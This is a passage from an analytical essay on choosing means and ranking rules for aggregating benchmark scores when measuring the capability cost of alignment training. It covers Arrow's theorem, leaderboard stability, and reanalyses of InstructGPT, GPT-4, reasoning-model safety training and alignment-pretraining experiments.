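Smith also showed that speeds need a different mean from times. If each program does the same amount of work, total work divided by total time is the harmonic mean of the speeds. For accuracy, the fixed quantity is the number of questions, so the same principle gives the arithmetic mean. If each benchmark has the same number of questions, that mean equals total correct answers divided by total questions. The arithmetic mean of accuracies is therefore the share of requests a model would get right if requests came in equal numbers from each benchmark. With usage data, one could instead weight each benchmark by its actual share of requests.

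In *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance*, John found that the research community was still unclear about which mean to use 14 years after Smith's paper. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, aims to end the dispute "once and for all" by separating two uses of a mean. When estimating a typical value from repeated measurements, the distribution of the data determines the right mean. When ranking systems, the distribution is irrelevant, and the choice depends on which changes matter equally. If equal percentage changes matter equally, the geometric mean is right. If equal absolute changes matter equally, the arithmetic mean is right for a measurement proportional to the thing one cares about, and the harmonic mean is right for a measurement inversely proportional to it.

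On this view, Smith's argument depends on the programs running one after another as parts of one job, but the programs in SPEC, a standard suite for testing processors, don't run that way. One takes 503 seconds on a certain machine and another takes 113, but nobody thinks the first is 4.5 times as important, so Nematallah recommends the geometric mean for SPEC.

Language benchmarks partly fit both cases. A model's score depends heavily on how hard the designers made the questions, and a low score doesn't make a subject unimportant. Nematallah makes the same argument about running times, and it supports counting percentage changes. But a wrong answer matters equally on any benchmark, which supports counting questions. Nematallah's framework makes the choice explicit but doesn't determine which option is right. A developer who wants to know how many more requests will fail after alignment training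 should use the arithmetic mean of accuracies, ideally weighted by usage.

### Accuracy, error rates and zeros

Unlike prices, accuracy has an upper limit, 100%, so the same result can also be reported as an error rate. Suppose accuracy falls from 98 to 96 on one benchmark and rises from 50 to 52 on another. The geometric mean of accuracy rises from 70.0 to 70.7, a gain of 0.9%. For the same answers, the error rates go from 2 and 50 to 4 and 48, and their geometric mean rises from 10.0 to 13.9, an increase of 39%.

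The arithmetic mean shows no change whether the scores are accuracies or error rates, because the mean error rate is always 100 minus the mean accuracy. Price statisticians didn't need to test whether an average gives the same result under both measures, since a price has no natural opposite. For accuracies, this test seems at least as reasonable as invariance to units, and the geometric mean fails it.

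Log-odds are one way out. If $p$ is the accuracy as a fraction, the log-odds are

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Swapping accuracy for error only reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the accuracy and error versions always agree. In the example, the mean log-odds fall from 1.95 to 1.63, which is a tax. The drop from 98 to 96 outweighs the gain from 50 to 52 because it doubles the number of errors.

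The drawback of log-odds is their extreme sensitivity near 0 and 100. A fall from 99.9 to 99.8 counts about as much as a fall from 50 to 33, even though it is a difference of only one answer on a 1,000-question test. Log-odds are infinite at 0 and 100, so analysts often add half a question to the counts of both right and wrong answers. The result for a nearly perfect model then depends heavily on the number of questions in the test.

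Scores of zero cause a similar problem for the geometric mean, and price statisticians leave out an item whose price is zero in one period. Very low scores are almost as bad. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the fall in SimpleQA from 1.90 to 0.28 would by itself lower a geometric mean of the six benchmarks by 27%, and the arithmetic mean by 0.27 points. Adding 1 to the SimpleQA scores, a common way to avoid zeros, would cut the effect on the geometric mean from 27% to 13%, but the choice of 1 rather than 0.1 is arbitrary.

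Nematallah counts this sensitivity as an advantage, because the arithmetic mean of ten equal scores can fall by at most 10%, even if one of them drops to zero. That seems right when a processor suddenly runs one program a hundred times slower, but when the base model could hardly answer anything on a benchmark, the sensitivity mostly amplifies noise.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of scale scores are on. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in 1946 by how much one can change them without losing information. Prices and lengths are on ratio scales, which have a true zero and an arbitrary unit. Celsius temperature is on an interval scale, where the zero is arbitrary too. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values matters. A comparison of means is meaningful if no permitted change of scale can reverse it.

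If each benchmark is on a ratio scale with its own arbitrary unit, only the geometric mean meets this condition. Changing the units multiplies each benchmark's score change by a separate constant, so when some scores rise and others fall, the choice of units can determine whether the arithmetic mean rises or falls. If the benchmarks are on interval scales with a common unit, the arithmetic mean meets the condition and the geometric mean does not. Subtracting the base scores cancels the zeros, so the difference in arithmetic means keeps its sign, but moving a zero can reverse a comparison of geometric means. Because chance correction moves the zero as well as changing the unit, it turned InstructGPT's 7.5% loss on the geometric mean into a gain. With ordinal scales, no mean meets the condition, and the only safe conclusion is that a model is better if it scores at least as high on every benchmark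 and higher on at least one.

If accuracy just means the share of questions answered correctly, it has a fixed zero and a fixed unit. Either mean is meaningful, and the theory of scales gives no reason to prefer one. If accuracy is only a sign of some underlying ability, the case for any mean is weaker, because going from 96% to 98% may take a larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 52%.

### What a mean lets one benchmark buy

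In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) changed its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Under the old formula, a gain in one component could offset an equal loss in another at any level, so a country could in principle make up for very poor schooling with enough income. The geometric mean makes that harder because a low score on one component lowers the overall index more than it did before.

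The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the side effects in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He argued that the change greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries compared with rich ones, and that most users would not notice. This happens because a geometric mean depends on percentage changes, so a 10% fall in one component needs a rise of about 11% in another to offset it. If a poor country scores 0.60 for longevity and 0.20 for income, a rise of only 0.022 in income offsets a fall of 0.06 in longevity. In a rich country with 0.90 on both, the same 0.06 fall needs a rise of 0.064.

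Francisco Rodríguez defended the new index. According to Ravallion's (2010) *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, he argued that such trade-offs were not relevant to the index and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Ravallion found this hard to reconcile with Rodríguez's view that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Another reply, NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, disputed the charge that the new index was biased against African countries by design.

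Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Ravallion's preferred alternative has more sensible trade-offs, but the official index produces more sensible rankings. Zambrano traced each index's problem to particular axioms and showed how to build an index without them.

Any composite of benchmark scores implies the same kind of trade-offs. Suppose alignment training lowers a model's accuracy from 90 to 88 on one benchmark. The table shows how much the model would have to gain on a second benchmark, where it scored 20, to keep the composite unchanged.

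| Composite | Gain needed on the second benchmark (points) |
|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of accuracy | 0.1 |
| Geometric mean of accuracy | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of accuracy | 2.0 |
| Mean log-odds | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean of error rates | 13.3 |

Rodríguez's defense would be reasonable if people used the composite only as a rough summary. It is harder to accept when a developer uses the composite to choose between training methods, because picking the method with the highest composite means accepting these exchange rates. Few people would knowingly give up 2 points on a test where the model scores near the maximum to gain a tenth of a point on one where it mostly fails.

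### How much leaderboards change

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated four language leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means, and the top rankings changed noticeably on two of them. The human result moved from 16th place to first on GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests, and from third to first on its harder successor SuperGLUE, ahead of Microsoft's DeBERTa. They concluded that the usual arithmetic means had wrongly made models look better than people.

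Their own tables point to a different cause. SuperGLUE's official score averages eight tasks, but the recalculated means also include two diagnostic tests, on which DeBERTa does worse than people. Separating the two changes gives this:

| SuperGLUE composite | Human | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, arithmetic mean | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight tasks, geometric mean | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Ten tasks, arithmetic mean | 89.4 | 88.3 |
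| Ten tasks, geometric mean | 88.7 | 87.6 |

Adding the two tests changes which model comes first, but changing the mean doesn't. DeBERTa also stays ahead on the original eight under the harmonic mean.

Something similar probably happened with GLUE. The geometric mean of the eight GLUE scores that Shavrina and Malykh list is 89.7 for DeBERTa and 85.1 for humans, but the overall geometric means they report are 86.3 for DeBERTa and 86.9 for humans. The overall figures would make sense if the models' means include a low score on GLUE's diagnostic test and the human mean leaves that test out.

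Their case for the harmonic mean is also doubtful. They cite Smith's advice to use it for rates, but Smith meant rates of work per second, and his reasoning favors the arithmetic mean for accuracies.

The rankings did not change on the other two leaderboards, XTREME and XGLUE, which cover many languages. XTREME does illustrate the problem with zeros, however. It has no human score for sentence retrieval, so the table shows 0.00001 instead. Shavrina and Malykh evidently left this value out of the human geometric mean, which is 93.2. Including it would have lowered the mean to 1.7.

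Rankings often stay the same when the type of mean changes, because the means differ substantially only when the individual ratios vary widely. Diewert shows that when the ratios average close to 1, their arithmetic mean exceeds their geometric mean by roughly half their variance. If alignment training moves each score up or down by about 5%, the two means differ by only about an eighth of a percentage point. A loss of nearly half the score on a single benchmark, as InstructGPT had on DROP, is enough to make them differ by two percentage points.

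## What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

Any mean of benchmark scores depends on the scale of those scores. Ordinal aggregation avoids this by using only rank orders. Each benchmark ranks the models, and a voting rule combines the rankings as if they were ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem matters less for alignment taxes than its reputation suggests, because it doesn't apply when only two models are compared and has known exceptions with three or more.

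### One base model and one aligned model

With two models, the obvious rule is to count the benchmarks on which each one scores higher and go with the majority. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that satisfies four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
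- It treats all voters equally, which for benchmarks means equal weights.
- It treats both alternatives equally. A rule that declared a tax only when two thirds of the benchmarks fell would fail here, because it would favor the aligned model, much as a presumption of innocence favors a defendant.
- If some votes switch to one alternative, the result never moves the other way, and a tie turns into a win for that alternative.

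Majority rule is also unaffected by normalization, since rescaling a benchmark doesn't change which model scored higher on it. Chance correction turned InstructGPT's zero-shot tax into a tiny gain, but the model still gains on three benchmarks and loses on five, so the result under majority rule is still a tax.

A majority count ignores the size of each change, so the tiny loss on WSC counts as much as the large one on DROP. It is also weak evidence when there are few benchmarks. Plain PPO, which shows a loss under every mean, gains on two benchmarks and loses on six. If a coin toss decided the direction on each benchmark, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time.

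More benchmarks would help if their errors were independent. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters who are each right more often than not is more reliable than any one of them. For example, if nine independent benchmarks each had a 60% chance of showing the true direction of a change in general ability, the majority would be right 73% of the time. But benchmarks that test similar skills tend to be wrong together, which makes the majority less reliable than that.

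Weighting the votes can account for the size of the score changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total benefit is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake in the outcome. If the stake is the size of the score change, a gain of 10 points adds 10 votes and a loss of 4 points subtracts 4. The total is then the sum of the score changes, so the weighted vote always agrees with the arithmetic mean. But it also depends on the scale of the scores, which voting was supposed to avoid.

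### A cycle among three models

Most studies of the alignment tax compare several training methods with the base model, and majority rule can then contradict itself. Suppose two methods, A and B, give these scores:

| Model | Knowledge | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Method A | 68 | 66 | 48 |
| Method B | 66 | 63 | 52 |

The base model beats A on knowledge and mathematics, so A has an alignment tax. A beats B on knowledge and instruction following, but B beats the base model on instruction following and mathematics, so B has no tax even though it loses to A. This is a Condorcet cycle. No model is best, because each loses to another on a majority of the benchmarks.

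The median score change has the same problem, even though it is expressed in points. With an odd number of benchmarks, the median change is negative exactly when most of the changes are negative. In the table, the median change is -2 points from the base model to A, from A to B, and from B back to the base model.

### The theorem

Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives five conditions, which apply to benchmarks as follows.

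| Condition | Meaning for benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible set of rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If one model scores higher than another on every benchmark, it ranks higher overall |
| Non-dictatorship | No single benchmark settles every comparison regardless of the others |
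| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two models depends only on how each benchmark orders those two |

Arrow's theorem states that no rule for ranking three or more models satisfies all five conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) proves a version for leaderboards, where the list of models can also change.

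Majority comparison satisfies every condition except social ordering. Ranking the models by a single benchmark satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. Most rules that people use to combine rankings violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's independence condition applies to a fixed set of models. If a researcher reruns a third model with a better prompt and its scores rise, the order of the base and aligned models should stay the same. On a leaderboard, that order should also stay the same when someone submits a new model.

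Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can be guaranteed, before the scores are known, to meet all of his conditions. It does not imply that every rule fails on every set of results. If a method scores below the base model on all benchmarks, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto will rank it lower. Majority comparison also gives a consistent ranking whenever there is no cycle.

### Win rates depend on the other models

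A popular ordinal method is the win rate, the share of comparisons with other models, over all benchmarks, that a model wins. With $n$ benchmarks, $m$ models and $s_{ik}$ as the score of model $i$ on benchmark $k$, and assuming no ties, it is

$$\text{win rate}_i = \frac{1}{n(m-1)} \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_{ik} > s_{jk}],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if model $i$ scores higher and 0 otherwise. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, has used it for its rankings. It gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that awards points for each place in a ranking.

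Zhang and Hardt use an example with nine tasks to show how adding a model can change the result. Their models have no particular roles, but here one is a base model, one is the aligned model, and C is a third model. The order is base, aligned, C on four tasks; aligned, C, base on three; and C, base, aligned on two. A fourth model, D, is then added without changing the order of the other three on any task.

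| Model | Wins with three models (out of 18) | Wins with D added (out of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 16 |
| Aligned | 10 | 19 |
| C | 7 | 9 |
| D | – | 10 |

With three models, the base and aligned models tie. With D included, the aligned model is ahead by 70% to 59%, an apparent gain from alignment. (Zhang and Hardt divide by 27 and 36, because they include each model among its own opponents. They print 17/36 for the base model's final win rate, where the rankings give 16/36, but the order is the same.)

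Including D helps the aligned model because the gap between two models' win rates depends on how many other models score between them. D scores between the aligned and base models on the three tasks where the aligned model beats the base model, which widens the gap in the aligned model's favor, but it does not score between them on the other six tasks.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that Arrow's independence condition excludes information about third options that can be relevant in the ordinary sense. This suggests a partial defense of win rates. If the other models were a representative sample, the number scoring between the base and aligned models would roughly indicate the size of the score change, which a plain majority vote ignores. But leaderboards contain whatever models people chose to submit, and many of those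 may be closely related.

Majority comparison avoids this problem. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that adding or removing other models doesn't change the number of tasks on which one model does at least as well as another. In the nine-task example, the base model beats the aligned model on six tasks with or without D. However, the aligned model beats C on seven tasks and C beats the base model on five, so majority comparison produces a cycle.

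Min-max normalization also violates independence, and adding a weak model can even turn a tax into a gain:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Min-max mean, three models | Min-max mean, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | 50 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Aligned | 50 | 58 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Third model | 40 | 40 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Fourth model | 10 | 45 | – | 13.9 |

The score change goes from −2.8 to +12.2 because the fourth model's score of 10 widens the scale of the first benchmark, which reduces the aligned model's loss there from 50 points to 20. The raw mean changes by −1 in both cases. Raw and chance-corrected means satisfy independence because their end points don't come from the models in the comparison.

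### How unstable leaderboards are in practice

Zhang and Hardt also measured how far rankings can move on seven cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, and eleven ordinal ones, which use win rates. They compared each benchmark's diversity with its sensitivity. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for random rankings. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking changes under the most disruptive irrelevant change their search found.

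For ordinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change was adding models. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched the remaining four fifths for the additions that would disturb that ranking most. For cardinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change was replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves all the models' scores on that task toward the guessing level, which is mathematically the same as lowering the task's weight in the average. Their search allowed one task's weight to fall to a hundredth of another's, or sometimes lower.

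Among both cardinal and ordinal benchmarks, those with more diverse tasks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity, measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, was 0.96 for the cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for the ordinal ones. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where diversity was 0.82, the worst change reversed 54% of the pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, where diversity was 0.16, it reversed 11%.

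In research on alignment taxes, a diverse set of benchmarks is more likely to reveal a loss in a particular skill, but it also makes the overall ranking of methods depend more on how researchers combine the scores.

These numbers describe worst cases, however, and few researchers would give one benchmark a hundred times the weight of another. When Zhang and Hardt required every task on the Hugging Face leaderboard to keep at least half of its correct answers, the share of reversed pairs fell to 13%. Random changes in weights are an even milder test. The ordinal results are also less dramatic than they look. On more than half of those benchmarks, some model moved at least halfway across the ranking, but seven of the eleven cover only 26 image generators, so the top fifth is about five models and moving halfway means moving two places.

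In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) assembled eight voting rules for benchmarks and applied several of them to GLUE and SuperGLUE. To test what happens when models are added in no particular order, they started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. They repeated this 50 times.

| Rule | Order changes on GLUE (30 systems) | Order changes on SuperGLUE (22 systems) |
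|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Copeland's rule ranks each system by the number of others it beats in majority comparisons minus the number that beat it. It was much more stable than Borda, though it produced more ties. The means never changed, since each system's mean depends only on its own scores.

The choice of rule also affected which system came first. With equal weights, SuperGLUE had no Condorcet winner, meaning no system that beat or tied every other in majority comparisons. But Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 systems could each become a Condorcet winner under some set of weights. A claim that a method has the smallest tax could depend just as heavily on the weights, at least when the methods are close.

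### Rankings that avoid the problem

Arrow required an aggregation rule to handle every possible set of rankings, but actual tests produce only some of them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to a particular suite of benchmarks, and looks for patterns in the rankings that make majority comparison safe.

Their main data were HELM's results for 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. Within each subject, they treated metrics such as accuracy, response time and output length as the voters.

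In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. When they used average rank instead, adding a model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison.

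The best-known pattern that prevents cycles is single-peakedness. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line so that each ranking has one top model and falls steadily on either side of it. Suppose a developer saves copies of a model at several points during safety training. Knowledge scores might be highest for the earliest copy, instruction-following scores for the latest and reasoning scores for one in between, with each score falling steadily away from its peak. The resulting rankings put different copies first, but they are single-peaked along the order of training.

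The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle. The winner is the median voter's favorite, which in this example is the copy with the best reasoning. Rankings of three models can be single-peaked only if some model never comes last, because the one in the middle of the line always beats at least one of its neighbors. The rankings that produce the cycle between the base model, A and B fail this check, since each of the three comes last on one benchmark.

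Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. They also tested two other patterns that prevent cycles, and 46% of the combinations had at least one of the three patterns throughout.

These figures are compatible with cycles in 51 subjects, because a subject counts as having a cycle if even one of its many combinations contains one. Most of the 3,486 combinations involve only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as the number of models grew.

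The 41% also mixes easy and hard cases. Four of the six metrics measured correctness in slightly different ways, so they nearly always agreed. Combinations of only those four metrics were single-peaked throughout in 99% of cases, compared with 33% for combinations that included time or length.

Patterns like single-peakedness rule out cycles, but majority comparison often gives a consistent order without them. With one accuracy metric plus time and length, only 40% of the individual rankings by subject were single-peaked, yet majority comparison gave a consistent order in 81%. On OpenML, a separate collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 datasets had one of the patterns, but majority comparison gave a consistent order on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others despite a cycle among lower-ranked models.

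This is indirect evidence about alignment taxes, because the voters were metrics within one exam rather than benchmarks of different skills. It does suggest checking for cycles before worrying about Arrow's theorem. If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a model that beats every other model or, failing that, using a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it.

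### Comparable scores

The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to use more information than rankings contain. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to numerical measures of each person's welfare and found that the impossibility remains if each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero. It disappears when some comparison between people is meaningful, such as whether one person gains more than another loses. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) calls richer, comparable information the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem.

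For benchmarks, the corresponding question is what one can compare between one test and another. Each answer permits different composites.

| What is comparable across benchmarks | Composite that satisfies Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and only rankings are meaningful | None |
| Nothing, though differences within each benchmark are meaningful | None |
| The size of score changes | Arithmetic mean |
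| The level of scores | Lowest score, or median with an odd number of benchmarks |
| Percentage changes, if all scores are positive | Geometric mean |

The median here is taken over each model's own scores, so ranking models by it can't produce a cycle. In the example with methods A and B, the medians are 60 for the base model, 66 for A and 63 for B. Comparing these medians makes sense only if a 66 on instruction following is better than a 60 on knowledge, which could easily be false if the questions differ in difficulty.

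Analysts make scores comparable by normalizing them, which involves an assumption whether or not they recognize it. Averaging raw accuracies treats one percentage point as equally important on every test, while chance correction gives equal importance to the distance from guessing to a perfect score. For InstructGPT, the choice between these methods determined whether the zero-shot composite showed an alignment tax.

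Min-max normalization breaks Arrow's independence condition. It may seem to avoid the assumption because its result doesn't change when a benchmark's unit or zero point changes, but Sen's result shows that any composite with this property must break one of Arrow's conditions.

Arrow rejected comparisons of welfare between people because adding one person's utility to another's seemed meaningless to him. The case for comparing benchmarks is stronger, at least when they all report accuracy, because we can observe and count correct answers. Zhang and Hardt note that a point may still be much easier to gain on one task than on another. Accuracy and BLEU don't even share a unit, so any exchange rate between them has to come from a judgment about how much a better translation is worth.

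## Before-and-after experiments and what they averaged

Researchers have run comparisons like the InstructGPT one on many other models, with different kinds of alignment training. In some experiments, every benchmark score moved in the same direction, so the choice of composite affects only the size of the tax or gain. In others, some scores rose and some fell, so whether the result is a tax or a gain depends on the weights and on which tests the researchers counted as capability.

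### Small models and large models

The first measurements suggested that small models have an alignment tax and large ones don't. Without doing any training for this test, Askell and colleagues put about 4,600 words of text, made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, in front of every question and compared the results with and without it. Their models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. With the extra text, the small models typically did worse on language and coding tests, presumably because it confused them, while the large ones did about as well as before. The large models showed little or no tax on HumanEval, a single test that asks for short Python functions, so that result doesn't depend on averaging across tests.

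Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern with actual training. They used RLHF to make Anthropic's models helpful and harmless, then compared each model before and after RLHF on seven tests. These were OpenBookQA and two ARC sets, which ask science questions; MMLU; HellaSwag; Lambada, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage; and TriviaQA, in which it recalls facts. Their headline result was the unweighted mean accuracy. Without solved examples in the prompt, the mean fell for small models and rose for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples, the large models scored about the same before and after.

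The sign of the average change for the large models looks fairly robust to reweighting, because Bai and colleagues report that these models improved on every test except TriviaQA. Only a heavy weight on TriviaQA could turn the average into a tax. But the exception may reflect the test's format, since the model writes its own answer on TriviaQA, while five of the other six tests are multiple choice. InstructGPT likewise gained on average on its accuracy tasks but not on the others. If alignment training tends to hurt short written answers, a mean made up mostly of multiple-choice tests would hide it.

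The gain without examples may also have little to do with knowledge. It disappeared once the prompt included examples of how to answer, so the raw models may just have been worse at working out what they were being asked to do.

Bai and colleagues warn that experiments on small models could mislead people who extrapolate from them. Much of the later research uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, smaller than the two that showed gains. It is unclear how far the warning applies to this research, because models of that size are far more capable today than in 2022.

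*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* used OpenLLaMA-3B in its main experiment and treated the instruction-tuned version as the base model. In each round of training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense accuracy first rose and then fell, so a researcher who stopped early and tested only common sense would have found a gain.

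The paper was right to keep its three groups of tests separate. In its plots of competing methods, the common-sense scores span only about 1.5 points and the reading scores about 7, so reading would dominate an average of the two. The remedy that worked best was averaging the parameters of the models from before and after RLHF. On two of three benchmarks, it beat mixing in pretraining text, a method close to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

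### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams written for people, ranging from law school admission to wine service. The unweighted mean rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

The changes on single exams are much larger. They run from −13.3 points on AP Microeconomics to +13.4 on AP Chemistry, two American exams that school students take for university credit. Other summaries of the same 28 changes give different signs:

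| Summary | Change after RLHF |
|---|---|
| Mean | +0.3 points |
| Median change | −1.7 points |
| Rises and falls | 13 and 15 |
| Geometric mean | +1.6% |
| Mean weighted by number of questions | −0.2 points |
| The same without the medical exam | +1.2 points |

The medical exam has 1,080 of the 3,338 questions, so its loss of 3.2 points makes the overall change negative when every question counts equally. The geometric mean rises because GPT-4 went from 5 to 8 correct answers out of 25 on the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition. Without those three extra answers, the geometric mean would barely change.

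Most of these exams are short, so chance could explain the big swings. The loss on AP Microeconomics is four questions out of 30, and the gain on AP Chemistry is eight out of 60. If the before and after scores are treated as independent, none of the 28 changes exceeds its 95% margin of error, and the margin for the mean is about ±2.9 points. The exams therefore support OpenAI's claim that there was no large change, but they can't rule out an average loss or gain of a point or two.

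OpenAI did not compare the models on the exams' written questions, because the way it collected written answers probably favors a model that follows instructions. This avoids an unfair comparison, but the exam results can't show whether alignment training made the model worse at writing.

### Safety training for reasoning models

The cost is much clearer in some reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They compared DirectRefusal, a dataset in which a short fixed thought precedes each refusal, with SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning. Their composite score was the unweighted mean of AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (harder school mathematics).

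| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Mean | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |

Every score fell, so any average with positive weights shows a tax. Depending on the weights, the tax is 4 to 10 points for SafeChain and 23 to 43 for DirectRefusal. Noise might explain part of the SafeChain tax, but not the DirectRefusal one, since SafeChain's loss on AIME24 is three problems out of 30 and the mean has a margin of error of about ±9 points, ignoring pairing. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could even improve reasoning on some tests.

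Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models on GPQA. Each lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, one lost 1 point and the other lost 8. The model that lost 8 points became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The choice of baseline matters here as much as the choice of average. The ordinary model that s1.1-32B was trained from has a mean of 40.8 on the three tests. Compared with that model, the SafeChain version scores more than 15 points higher, because the reasoning training added far more than the safety training took away.

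In *Safety Tax* the composite affects only the size of the loss, but it matters more when researchers compare remedies. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety examples damage reasoning when their style differs too much from the model's own. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the examples from three safety datasets in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten version of each dataset. All six trained models scored below the starting model on all four reasoning tests.

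On two of the datasets, rewriting helped on every test and raised the mean by 30.2 and 21.2 points, so the conclusion that it helped doesn't depend on how the tests are weighted either. On the third dataset, STAR-1, whether rewriting helped depends on the weights.

| Test | Questions | Starting model | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 198 | 39.9 | 31.3 | 34.8 |
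| MATH500 | 500 | 81.4 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 28.7 | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Mean, equal weights | – | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| Mean, weighted by questions | – | 35.6 | 18.0 | 15.8 |

With equal weights, rewriting saves 3.4 points. If every question counts equally, MMLU-Pro gets 86% of the weight and rewriting costs 2.2 points.

Equal weights seem more sensible here because the MMLU-Pro scores are suspect. Random guessing would get more than 10% on that test, so a model at 7.6% must often have given no usable answer. Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and a reasoning model can reach that limit before it answers. Even the starting model scored only half the 57.4 that an ordinary Qwen model of the same size got. If scores at or near the guessing level count as zero, the two methods tie on MMLU-Pro and rewriting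 wins overall.

### Aligned examples in the pretraining data

Alignment work can also start before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, a model that saw these documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model without them.

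All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, and Tice and colleagues tested them on seven benchmarks. They reported a loss of 2 to 4 points in the unweighted mean. The table gives four summaries of the difference from the model without the documents. The means come from scores rounded to whole points, so the last digit is approximate.

| When the model saw the documents | Mean | Mean after chance correction | Geometric mean | Median change |
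|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | −4.6 | −6.8 | −9.1% | −2 |
| In roughly the last tenth | −2.1 | −3.7 | −3.5% | −1 |
| At the very end | −1.9 | −2.7 | −4.3% | −1 |

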